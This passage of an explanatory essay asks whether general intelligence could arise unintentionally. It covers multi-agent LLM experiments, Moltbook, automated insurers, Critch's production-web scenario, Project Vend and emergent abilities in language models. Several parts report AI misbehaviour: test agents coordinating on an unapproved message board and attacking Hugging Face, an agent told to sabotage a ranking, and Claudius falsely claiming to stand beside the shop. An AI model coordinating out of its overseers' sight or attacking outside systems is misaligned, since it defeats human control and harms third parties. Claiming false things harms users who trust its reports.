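Even good advice did not always help. In another experiment, teams had to rank 15 items by usefulness after a crash on the Moon, and one agent had NASA's reasons for the correct ranking. The teams' errors were 79 per cent larger than that agent's when it worked alone. Telling the teams who the expert was made no real difference, as their errors were still 82 per cent larger. In one discussion, the expert explained that a heating unit was not very useful because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their suits controlled the temperature. Another agent praised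 these points, then proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise.

Pappu and colleagues contrast this with human teams, which in earlier research matched their expert once they knew who it was. They suspect that training models to be agreeable causes the compromises, but they haven't tested this. Larger teams of agents did worse relative to the expert. The compromises also meant that an agent instructed to sabotage the ranking did little damage. The Moon experiment used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both small and now old, so current models may defer to experts more readily.

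The problem also occurs outside ranking exercises. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 3,211 failed team runs in fields including medicine, coding and finance. Many failures appeared only after the agents first saw one another's answers, and teams often failed to recover from a mistake or agreed on a wrong answer. Because these runs all failed, they can't show how often seeing other agents' answers prevented a mistake.

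Some failures have more to do with how people set up the team. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 records of teams running in seven software frameworks, mostly with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Depending on the framework, the teams failed at 41 to 86.7 per cent of their tasks. Agents repeated steps or did not detect that they had finished. In one case, an agent in charge of a phone app had the required username format but did not pass it to its supervisor agent, which kept trying to log in with the wrong username.

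Cemri and colleagues did not run a single agent on the same tasks, so these failure rates do not show that teams do worse than single agents. Organisation did affect the results, though, even when the models stayed the same. In one framework, an agent was ending conversations before the senior agent had agreed. When the researchers gave the senior agent the final say, the success rate rose by 9.4 per cent. A firm could make the same kind of repair, but someone would first have to notice the fault and decide what the team should do instead.

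### Roles that nobody assigned

Agents can sometimes organise themselves without such help. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a game in which each picks a whole number and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot see one another's choices, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

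If the target is 63 and all ten agents choose 6, the total is 60. If they all choose 7, it is 70. They can reach 63 only if some choose different numbers from others, but nobody has told them who should change. Riedl ran the game 600 times with three sets of instructions. Some agents received only the rules, some also received an invented personality, and a third group received the rules, a personality and an instruction to think about what the others might do. Agents in the third group were the most likely to settle into distinct roles.

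Riedl also looked for patterns that existed only at the level of the group. One of the measures was

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here *V* is how far the group's total is from the target, *Xₖ* is the choice of agent *k*, and *t* is the round. *I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *S* is positive if the group's error in one round predicts its next error better than the ten separate choices do when their predictions are added up. *S* tended to be positive under all three sets of instructions, but the evidence was strong only when Riedl combined the games. Only about 3.5 per cent of individual games passed the usual significance test, and chance alone would produce about 5 per cent.

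This is emergence in the weak sense, and nobody planned which agent would take which role. But it did little to help the groups succeed. Their success rates did not differ significantly between the three sets of instructions, and in preliminary trials each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8 per cent. A single agent could find any target from 0 to 100 in at most seven guesses by halving the range each time. The game is difficult mainly because ten agents have to play it together, and Riedl does not claim that the groups did better than individual agents.

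### Moltbook

Agents have also organised themselves outside experiments. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Agents write posts, comment and vote, as people do on the discussion site Reddit. According to the homepage reproduced in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), the site had more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. Even if every post had a different author, nearly half of the agents would never have written one.

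Attention soon became concentrated on a few members and posts, as it does in human online communities. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10 per cent of posts received 96.64 per cent of the upvotes, a more unequal distribution than in human social networks. Nobody needed to plan this pattern, but it is weak evidence of intelligence, because a site that shows popular posts to more readers could produce it even if the readers voted at random.

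There is also some evidence that the agents adapted to one another. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, came to follow the norms of particular communities, and enforced those norms on others. Learning what its readers like may not make an agent better at anything else. The study examined motivation, norms, incentives and emotion, not whether the agents became better at solving problems.

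*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that posting on Moltbook is an "as-if performance" of social life. The suspicion is reasonable because language models learn from large amounts of human conversation. They could produce what looks like a community by writing what people on a forum would write, without using anything they read on Moltbook.

It is also uncertain how much of the activity was the agents' own. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes a platform with no human users in the loop, but this is how Moltbook is meant to work, not a measurement. Agents do not have to link their accounts to a human operator, so an outsider often can't tell who is behind one. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) says more cautiously that the agents "may operate autonomously". *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report on an exposed Moltbook database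 in which the security company Wiz calls the site "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control". If people wrote or requested many of the posts, some of the organisation on Moltbook was human. Vinge's network of computers and users had the same difficulty.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents had coordinated on a message board that nobody had approved. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary with the same title. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* puts the number of messages at more than 70,000.

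This is stronger evidence of unplanned organisation than Moltbook, whose founders intended the agents to meet. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, and no one had asked them to form a group. A large number of agents can evidently find one another, share work and pursue a joint project without their developers intending it.

The incident is much weaker evidence that general ability can come from narrow parts. Greenblatt reports that the main model involved was one of OpenAI's internal models, and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. OpenAI had built these models to be broadly capable, and each agent could already read a message on an unfamiliar subject, judge whether it was useful and decide what to do next. The incident also offers no comparison with a single agent that had the computing budget of all 1,200, so we don't know how much the group added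 beyond extra attempts.

The retailer's stock and pricing programs could not have organised themselves this way, because a program that can read only stock levels could not interpret a request for help.

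## Whether an organisation stays intelligent when software replaces its people

General intelligence could also arise unintentionally if an organisation that already has it replaces its people with software. A furniture retailer with competent staff will usually find a way to comply with a new customs rule, even if none of them has seen one like it before. Suppose the retailer replaces its employees with software one job at a time and never loses this ability to handle unfamiliar problems. When the last employee leaves, the retailer is an artificial system with general intelligence, though each manager who replaced a job may only have wanted to save a salary.

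The argument depends on where the ability comes from. If it comes from how the retailer is organised, it might survive the staff leaving. If it comes from the staff, the retailer will lose it when they leave, unless the software that replaces them has it too.

### What a group can do that its members cannot

Tomašev and colleagues compare groups of AI agents to corporations. They take the idea of a group agent from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit (2011). A group agent is a group that acts on its own beliefs and goals, which can differ from those of its members.

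Suppose an insurance company's claims committee must pay a claim if the policy was in force and covers the damage. Anna thinks both are true, so she would pay. Ben thinks the policy was in force but does not cover the damage, and Carla thinks it covers the damage but had lapsed, so both would refuse. If the three vote on whether to pay, they refuse. But if they vote on each question separately, two of the three agree that the policy was in force and two agree that it covers the damage, so the company pays, even though most of the committee thinks it should not.

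A company's views therefore depend partly on its procedures. Software can take over the procedure in this example, since a few lines of code could count the votes. Anna, Ben and Carla still have to do the hard part, which is judging whether the policy covers the damage.

Bostrom calls a far more capable group a "collective superintelligence". *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of another chapter of his book, explains that such a system is made up of smaller intellects and can be improved by adding more of them or organising them better. It is best at work that can be split into parts and done at the same time. Looking for a fact on the internet is the summary's example of work that does not split well. A person who thought and typed ten times faster would find the fact in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at ordinary speed would find it only a little sooner than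 one. Bostrom's definition assumes that the parts are intellects, so it does not cover what happens when simpler parts replace them.

Markets organise people without putting them in a group. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices combine knowledge scattered among many people, which no central planner could collect. The price of wheat after a drought, for example, reflects what farmers and bakers know about their own businesses.

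Software could adjust that price every second, but the price would still reflect only what somebody noticed, such as a poor harvest. People can learn from it that wheat has become expensive, but not what to do about it. A high price might prompt a baker to invent a good loaf that needs half the flour, but she has to come up with the idea herself. A market solves many kinds of problem because the people in it do, so digitising its prices would not be enough to make an artificial general problem-solver.

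### Whether groups have a general ability of their own

Some experimental evidence suggests that a group's ability depends on more than the ability of its members. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley et al., 2010) examined whether groups that do well on one task tend to do well on others, as Spearman had found for individuals. The researchers randomly assigned 699 people to groups.

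In the first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and negotiated over limited resources, then played draughts against a computer. Scores on the different tasks had an average correlation of 0.28. A single factor, which the researchers called *c*, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation, compared with 18 per cent for the next factor. A group's performance at draughts had a correlation of 0.52 with its *c* and 0.18 with its members' average intelligence. The second correlation was too small to distinguish from chance with so few groups.

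The second study used 152 groups of two to five people and found a similar factor, which explained 44 per cent of the variation. The final task was an architectural design problem. Among 63 people who did it alone, the more intelligent did better, but in groups the members' average intelligence again predicted performance poorly. Groups had a higher *c* if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and a lower one if a few people did most of the talking.

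If these results are right, how people work together matters a great deal, which supports the view that general ability comes from organisation. However, Crede and Howardson (2017) dispute them in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*. They reanalysed six samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also thought that some groups had not tried very hard. A group that doesn't try will do badly on everything, which makes scores on unrelated tasks rise and fall together even if there is no general ability.

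In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) reviewed 14 studies and found that every attempt by Woolley or her collaborators to reproduce the factor, *c*, had succeeded, while every attempt by independent researchers had partly or completely failed. Across 857 groups, the correlation between *c* and performance on a separate task was 0.26, so *c* accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in performance. In the few studies that measured members' average IQ, it had almost no correlation with group performance (0.06), although earlier reviews had put the figure at 0.28. About 80 per cent of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably.

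In the same year, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for the factor. How members collaborated was the best predictor of collective intelligence, followed by their individual skill and the make-up of the group. Woolley co-wrote the paper, so it is not the independent confirmation that Rowe and colleagues wanted. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025), which also analysed 22 studies of 1,356 groups, favours a more complicated model with three factors: collective memory, attention and reasoning.

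Groups that communicate through computers most resemble a network of software, and the evidence on them conflicts. Barlow and Dennis (2016), in *Not As Smart As We Think*, found no general factor in such groups. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, which Woolley co-wrote, found one that explained 41 per cent of the variation among groups that could only send text, compared with 49 per cent among groups that met in person. The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. Graf-Drasch, Gimpel and colleagues (2021), in *Task structure as a boundary condition for collective intelligence*, compared 21 experiments and found the factor across well-structured tasks but not across ill-structured ones. The evidence is therefore weakest for the problems that matter most here. A new customs rule, for example, is an ill-structured problem because the first job is to work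 out what it affects.

Even if the factor is real, the research tested only groups of people. Like the general factor in individuals, *c* describes which groups do better than others, and even the lowest-scoring group could have discussed a customs rule. The research suggests that a company could lose ability by organising its staff badly, but it gives no reason to think that good organisation would preserve that ability once the staff had gone.

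### An insurer that replaces its staff one job at a time

Imagine an insurer with 100 employees. Forty handle claims, 25 answer the phones, and 20 price and sell policies. The other 15 are four lawyers, six software engineers, two buyers who hire repair firms, and three managers. The company replaces them one at a time with ordinary business software, which follows rules that somebody has written.

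Three unfamiliar events will test it. A burglar opens a customer's voice-controlled lock by playing a recording of her voice, but her policy covers theft only after "forced entry". A new law forbids insurers to use postcodes when setting premiums. The firm that dries out flooded houses for the insurer goes bankrupt in the middle of a wet winter.

The company starts with the claims department and replaces 38 of the 40 handlers. The software pays or refuses ordinary claims and passes the unusual ones to the two people left. When the burglary comes in, one of them talks to a lawyer, decides that tricking a lock should count as forcing it, and asks an engineer to add a rule. The company can still deal with the new law and the bankrupt supplier. It relies on people for everything new, though a visitor might miss this on learning that software settles 99.5 per cent of claims.

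Next, software replaces the people who answer the phones. The company still handles the burglary correctly, but it may be slower to notice a pattern. An employee who took three calls in a week about the same lock might have mentioned it to someone at lunch. The software records each call as "burglary, no forced entry", the nearest category it has.

When the last two claims handlers leave, the software keeps running but refuses the burglary claim. The customer gets a polite letter, and so does the next customer. If the first customer sues, a lawyer at the company will find out what happened and can have the rule changed, so the company still has some ability to deal with a new kind of claim. It loses that ability when nobody left at the company both understands complaints and has the authority to act on them.

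To comply with the new law, the company needs at least a lawyer who understands what it forbids and an engineer who knows that the pricing program uses postcodes. If software replaces the lawyers first, the engineers could change the program but don't know that they have to, and if it replaces the engineers first, the lawyers know that the company is breaking the law but can't stop it. The organisation can therefore do something that neither employee could do alone, but only if both of them understand something new to them.

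The supplier's bankruptcy seems easier because the software can call the next firm on its list, but in a wet winter every firm on the list may be busy. The two buyers might then rent dehumidifiers from a company that supplies building sites, or put customers in holiday flats that are empty until spring, but once the buyers have gone, the company has only the list.

The insurer stops being a general problem-solver gradually. It loses its ability to cope with each kind of surprise at a different stage, depending on who leaves first, and on ordinary days nobody would notice. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, if someone steals chewing gum from a branch of the American retailer Target, an employee can react at once, but the company does no new thinking. It did its thinking over months or years, when it set up the procedures and incentives that put the employee there. The insurer's rules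 similarly preserve the thinking of people who have left, and can make the company look clever for a long time, until something happens that those people did not anticipate.

Whether the company would dismiss its last claims handler depends on how often unusual claims arise. Suppose she costs £50,000 a year, and each unusual claim that the software gets wrong costs £5,000 in legal fees and compensation. If the company receives 20,000 claims a year and one in 200 is unusual, the mistakes would cost £500,000, so it pays to keep her. If only one in 4,000 is unusual, they would cost £25,000, and it is cheaper to dismiss her and accept the mistakes. Commercial pressure can therefore lead a company to give up general ability as well as to acquire it.

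The thought experiment supports the objection that a digitised organisation gets its generality from the people who handle exceptions. Ordinary companies also rely on outsiders, such as lawyers and consultants, when they are stuck, but those outsiders are people too, so the comparison doesn't show what the software could do on its own.

A better reply is that the replacements could be agents built on a good language model rather than ordinary business software. Such an agent could read the burglary claim, recognise that whoever wrote "forced entry" was not thinking of voice-controlled locks, and recommend paying. With similar agents in place of the lawyers, engineers and buyers, the insurer might pass all three tests without any staff. It would need these agents only in the few jobs where unfamiliar problems arise, and simple programs could do the rest. A laboratory would have deliberately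 made the language model as general as it could, but the outcome could still be unintended because nobody would have set out to build an artificial insurer that could cope with anything.

### Competition that automates whole industries

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) describes how competition could push companies this far. In his story of a "production web", researchers publish a new method for combining language processing with planning. Technology companies use it to make software that helps managers, who find that it can do nearly all of their work, including settling some conflicts between staff. Companies that do not adopt the software fall behind. The mostly automated companies start trading with one another, and one develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within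 a few years, most companies in the web have no human workers. Even their boards cannot tell whether the companies still serve people, and humans eventually go extinct as industry uses up resources such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch retells the production web story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves to keep up with the rapid trade. The result is the same each time. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant, who will get there whoever is in front and even if one of them wanders off for a moment. The order of the insurer's dismissals decided which ability it lost first, but on Critch's account the order does not change the final outcome, because a company that keeps slow human staff in any department loses business to a competitor that does not.

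Critch's story illustrates well how the whole might come about without anyone planning it, though it is not a forecast based on data. It does not show general ability arising from narrow programs, because its software is broad enough from the start to run a department and settle quarrels.

Dwarkesh Patel (2025) makes an even stronger assumption in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagining a company whose workers and managers are all AGIs. He says he is only "25% sure" that his description is roughly right. In his view, people pay too much attention to how clever each AI will be and too little to the advantages of being digital. A company could copy its best engineer a million times, or copy a whole team that works well together. A central AI could send out specialised copies of itself and absorb what they had learned. Google's chief executive cannot oversee 200,000 employees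 in person, but copies of an AI chief executive could review every product.

Patel's essay helps explain why competition between today's companies is a weak substitute for natural selection, though it assumes AGI and so cannot show where AGI would come from. He quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best corporations have not multiplied and replaced all the others. Branwen answers that corporations consist of people and cannot copy themselves. A rival can imitate a good insurer's prices but can't reproduce the habits of the insurer's claims department. An automated company could copy itself exactly, try variations and keep the ones that made the most money, which is much closer to how ants evolved.

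Patel expects profits and losses to remain the outside check on a company's internal planning. But if surprises are rare and cost little, an insurer that handles them badly may make more money than one that handles them well, and copies of the more profitable insurer will spread.

### Agents that have done office work and run a shop

The production web and the automated firm both need agents that can do whole jobs. In *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested whether agents can do this in a simulated software company with its own code store, shared documents, project tracker and chat system. They wrote 175 tasks in areas such as programming, project management and finance. Language models played the agent's colleagues, each with a name, a role and some information the agent might need. In one finance task, the agent had to work out that it should ask the finance director its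 questions.

The best of the 12 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3 per cent of the tasks without help. Its score was 39.3 per cent on a measure that gives partial credit:

score = ½ × (share of points earned) + ½ × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0)

These two results imply that it earned about 48 per cent of all the points, and only about a quarter of the points on the tasks it failed. It therefore tended to fail well before the end of a task. More capable models have come out since and would probably do better.

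But a higher score would not settle whether agents could replace the insurer's last employees. Xu and colleagues mostly chose tasks with clear goals and success criteria, and wrote them so that a person could finish without asking for further instructions. The agent did not have to discover that there was a problem, and discovering the problem was the difficulty with the voice-controlled lock.

Anthropic's Project Vend gave an agent more responsibility and a less orderly environment. For a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, made up of a fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs made Claudius responsible for managing stock, setting prices and avoiding bankruptcy. It could research products, take notes and talk to customers, according to VendingMarketWatch's *Can AI run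 a successful vending business?* (2025).

Claudius lost money. The Decoder reports that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value. At one point it claimed to be standing beside the machine and described the clothes it said it was wearing. A new shop assistant might also give too many discounts, but would not make the second kind of mistake.

The second phase went better. Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and opened shops in New York and London. It gave Claudius tools for setting reminders and for taking payment before placing an order, which made it harder for customers to cheat. Anthropic also appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to put more pressure on Claudius to perform. The business became profitable, and loss-making weeks mostly stopped. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80 per cent and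 giveaways by half, but that Cash had trouble exercising authority. The agents also debated "eternal transcendence".

The results show that an organisation of agents can run a simple business at a profit, but not how much the new chief executive helped, because Anthropic changed the models, the tools and the management together. The hardest problem the shop faced was that its own way of working lost money. Staff at Anthropic and Andon Labs noticed the losses, worked out the cause and redesigned the business, doing for Claudius what the last claims handlers did for the insurer. To show that the organisation was general by itself, the agents would have had to notice the losses and reorganise the shop without human help.

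### Software that hires people

An automated company could also pay people to help where it is weak. The insurer that cannot justify a full-time claims handler might pay a solicitor for an hour when it needs one. Tomašev and colleagues would still call a network that did this a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work while people did only narrow or physical tasks.

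Claudius met part of this description because people restocked the fridge, which it could not do itself. But they had also told it to make a profit by selling popular products, so it did not set its own objectives. If that rules it out, hardly any commercial system could qualify, because owners nearly always want profit. The description is more useful if it allows owners to ask for profit as long as the system chooses how to pursue it. An insurer's software would meet this condition if it decided by itself to stop covering houses near rivers and start covering boats.

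A narrow task is harder to define. Suppose the software receives the burglary claim, detects that the wording of the policy does not fit, and asks a solicitor whether playing a recording to a lock is "forced entry" in law. The software has worked out what to ask, and the solicitor only has to answer one question. If the software just forwards the customer's letter and asks what the company should do, the solicitor has to understand the whole problem.

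Commercial pressure initially favours the second arrangement, because a program that forwards whatever it cannot match is much easier to write than one that works out what is wrong. The company might move to the first arrangement as language models get cheaper relative to solicitors. The change would barely show in its accounts, since it would employ nobody and pay a few legal bills either way, but it would be a patchwork AGI, even in the weaker sense, only under the first arrangement.

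## General ability as a side effect of training for something else

Retailers and insurers pay for software that increases sales or settles claims more cheaply, and few of them would pay extra for general intelligence. If commercial pressure produces it anyway, it will be as a side effect of pursuing other goals. Natural selection has produced general intelligence this way at least once, in humans, by favouring animals that left more descendants.

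### The precedent of evolution

Some writers take the evolution of human intelligence as a sign that people will soon build AGI. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine this argument in detail in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* They quote Hans Moravec, who made a comparison with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavy things could fly long before people managed it. Chalmers argued that if evolution could produce human intelligence by purely mechanical means, we can probably produce it too.

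Moravec and Chalmers were thinking of engineers trying to build AGI. Evolution looks like an even better precedent for AGI that nobody intends, because it wasn't aiming for general intelligence either. Selection for reproduction might favour general ability because an animal has to find food, escape predators, attract a mate and survive droughts to leave descendants, and a general ability would help with all of these.

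General ability is worth having only where its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and most animals manage without it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a better brain may use more energy and take longer to mature. It is also less useful in a very dangerous environment, because an animal that will probably die young has little time to use what it learns.

Evolution also needed an enormous number of attempts. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing power it would take to repeat them. There are about 10¹⁹ insects in the world, and a fruit fly has about 10⁵ neurons, which gives 10²⁴ insect neurons, or 10²⁵ with a generous allowance for other animals. A very simple simulation of one neuron takes about 1,000 calculations a second. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer would have to run a billion times faster than life, so it would need

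10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ calculations per second

Shulman and Bostrom give a range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ floating-point operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulation is. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10¹⁶. If computers kept improving at the rate they cite, a tenfold increase every 6.7 years, reaching 10³⁷ would take about 140 years.

Much of evolution went into things unrelated to intelligence, such as contests between immune systems and parasites, or producing the same lethal mutations again and again. Shulman and Bostrom say that an engineer could avoid this waste, and that the saving might be a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or even 10²⁵. Bostrom also expects an evolutionary process guided by a programmer with foresight to be far more efficient than a blind one. But much of this saving comes from selecting for intelligence. A process that selects for something else, such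 as sofa sales, might not make the same saving, so the estimate favours deliberate projects over accidental ones. It does not rule out accidents, since there may be much faster ways to reach general intelligence than repeating evolution.

### Seeing only the successes

The argument also assumes that the evolution of intelligence on Earth was not a fluke. Shulman and Bostrom consider that intelligence may be easy to evolve, so that most planets with life eventually produce it, or may take such luck that only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both cases, anyone who asks which is true lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

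The right conclusion depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Imagine 1,000 planets with life. If intelligence evolves easily, a civilisation appears on all of them, and if it is hard to evolve, on only one. According to the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were a random sample of all observers. Every observer would see a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that was easy or hard, so our seeing one is not evidence either way. Under the self-indication assumption, we should also favour theories on which more observers exist, which here multiplies the odds that intelligence evolves easily by 1,000. This would rescue the argument from evolution, but the assumption has strange consequences. For example, anyone who accepts it and gives any chance to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain that there are.

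Without the self-indication assumption, the argument needs evidence undistorted by the selection effect. Our own ancestors must have evolved whatever human intelligence requires, but other branches of life did not have to. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved complex memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever separately from us. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube.

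A simple nervous system therefore can't have been extraordinarily unlikely to develop into a clever animal's brain. However, Shulman and Bostrom note that all these animals inherited their nervous systems from a common ancestor, and that nervous systems evolved only once. The animals' ways of thinking may also be a dead end, like the methods of a chess program, which are hard to extend to other problems.

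The timing of evolution provides further evidence. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an analogy from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have an hour to pick several locks by trial and error and we hear only about those who succeed. If there were many hard locks, a typical success would come just before the hour was up. In the simplest model of evolution, the chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*. Earth should be habitable for about 5.5 billion years in all, and humans appeared about 80 per cent of the way through, with about 1.1 billion years left. Among planets where intelligence evolves, the share where it does so at least this early is 0.8ⁿ, which is 21 per cent for seven hard steps and about 1 per cent for 20. So there were probably only a few hard steps, although the timing doesn't show how hard each one was.

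The evolution of intelligent life may have involved no "hard steps". *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) proposes an alternative model without them. According to Smithsonian Magazine, its lead author, Dan Mills, said that the transitions leading to humans may not have been unlikely in the time available.

Selection for reproduction seems to have had more than a tiny chance of producing clever animals, though it took hundreds of millions of years.

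### Abilities learned from digitised text

Language models are a closer precedent, and they depend on digitisation in a way that Arthur's account of connected business processes does not cover. As people moved their letters, manuals, arguments and programs onto computers, they produced a vast amount of text and code that software could read, though hardly any of them wrote it to train a machine.

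During training, a language model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training program then slightly changes the numbers inside the model, called parameters, to make the correct word more probable. It does this again and again, across an enormous amount of text. The penalty for each guess, called the loss, is

loss = −log(probability given to the correct word)

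With natural logarithms, a model that gives the correct word a probability of 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 1 per cent has a loss of 4.6.

Almost any knowledge can help with predicting words, even though the task may sound narrow. The most reliable way to predict what follows "twelve chairs at £40 each came to a total of" is to multiply. Predicting the English half of a bilingual leaflet requires some translation, and predicting the next line of a program requires some programming. Nobody has to set these exercises separately, because the text is full of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

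OpenAI's early models show how far this went. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), developers trained the first, GPT-1, on a large body of text and then on labelled examples. GPT-2, in 2019, could translate some French into English without this second step. It translated badly, but OpenAI had tried to remove non-English pages from the training text, so the model must have learned from the little French that remained. GPT-3, in 2020, could attempt a new task described in the prompt, perhaps with a few examples, without any change to its parameters. It got about 80 per cent of three-digit additions right.

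This is good evidence that training for one thing can produce many abilities that nobody specified, but weaker evidence that intelligence can arise from unintelligent material. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple parts that follow simple rules produce complex behaviour, as when many molecules together behave like a fluid. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system extracts its complexity from a complex environment. The paper puts language models in the second category because they learn from huge collections of text. People who already had general intelligence wrote most of that text, so the training could draw on a great deal of general ability.

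### Whether the abilities appear suddenly

Researchers disagree about whether anyone could have predicted these abilities. In 2022, Wei and colleagues used "emergent" in an unusual sense, to describe an ability that large models have, small ones lack, and nobody could predict by extrapolating from the small ones. Three-digit addition seems to fit this definition. Krakauer and colleagues report that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

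In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that such jumps might be a mirage caused by how researchers score the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a score such as the share of exactly correct answers can jump while the probability of each correct word rises smoothly. A sum, for example, counts as correct only if every digit is correct. If each answer has three digits and a model has the same independent chance of getting each one right, its chance of a correct sum is the cube of its chance for one digit. On that assumption, the three models would get about 22, 43 and 93 per cent of digits right.

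The gaps in size between the models are also unequal. The step from 6 to 13 billion parameters is about one doubling, and the step from 13 to 175 billion is nearly four. On these assumptions, the share of correct digits rises by about 19 percentage points per doubling at first and about 13 later, which is a fairly steady improvement rather than a sudden leap. Real digits are not independent, because a mistake in carrying affects the next column, but the example shows how much the scoring can matter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about any test that turns a gradual improvement into a pass or a fail.

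Smoother scores do not remove every jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their training loss instead of their size. They found that some abilities appear when the loss falls to a tipping point, even with continuous scores. The same paper reports an argument by Lu and colleagues that the supposedly emergent abilities come from memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, which means learning from examples in the prompt. But in-context learning is itself a side effect of learning to predict text, and it may be the most important one. It is closer to general intelligence in Chollet's sense than addition is, because it lets a model attempt a new task after seeing only a few examples.

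Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, think both sides have overlooked the role of chance. They trained hundreds of small models on addition, varying the random seed that determines where training starts, and tested them on longer numbers than those in the training examples. At many sizes, most models either did well or failed. The proportion that did well rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could easily see a smaller model fail and a larger one succeed, and conclude that the ability appears at a particular size. The two groups also appeared with a continuous score, so the scoring had not created them.

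The researchers found a similar split in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its final layers in 80 different ways and trained each version again on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most versions scored close to zero because they had not learned to answer in the required format. At 10 per cent, some versions learned the format and others did not. Above 20 per cent, all versions scored about as well as guessing or better. A model three times the size learned the format reliably at 10 per cent.

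In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined what changes inside language models when an ability appears. They studied models of five sizes, with ten training runs for each. In one test, a model saw a sequence that had started to repeat and had to supply the next item. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. Those that succeeded learned it abruptly and at different points in training.

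The change involved attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model uses for its next prediction. Before the ability appeared, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one attended to the previous item and another to the item to be copied, and the ability depended on both. When Baherwani and colleagues transferred the attention patterns of 16 heads to a version of the model saved just before the ability appeared, that version immediately gained most of the ability.

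Nobody assigned those heads their roles. As in the translation system with thousands of small experts, the parts came to work together because one training process adjusted them all. These experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones, so chance may matter less in large models.

### Whether anyone intended it

The dispute about suddenness is about what developers can predict, but a result is unintended only if they did not aim at it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its designers did not foresee all its moves, but they did intend it to play well. Similarly, OpenAI may not have expected GPT-2 to learn to translate French as a side effect of its training, but general ability was already the company's goal, since its 2018 charter committed it to trying to build AGI.

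Other companies had ordinary reasons to predict text. A phone keyboard maker, for instance, wants software that suggests the next word. It might have discovered general abilities by accident if it had kept enlarging its model. But it would probably have stopped once the suggestions were good enough, because a larger model costs more to train and uses more of the phone's battery. Going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters makes more sense for a company that hopes for general ability.

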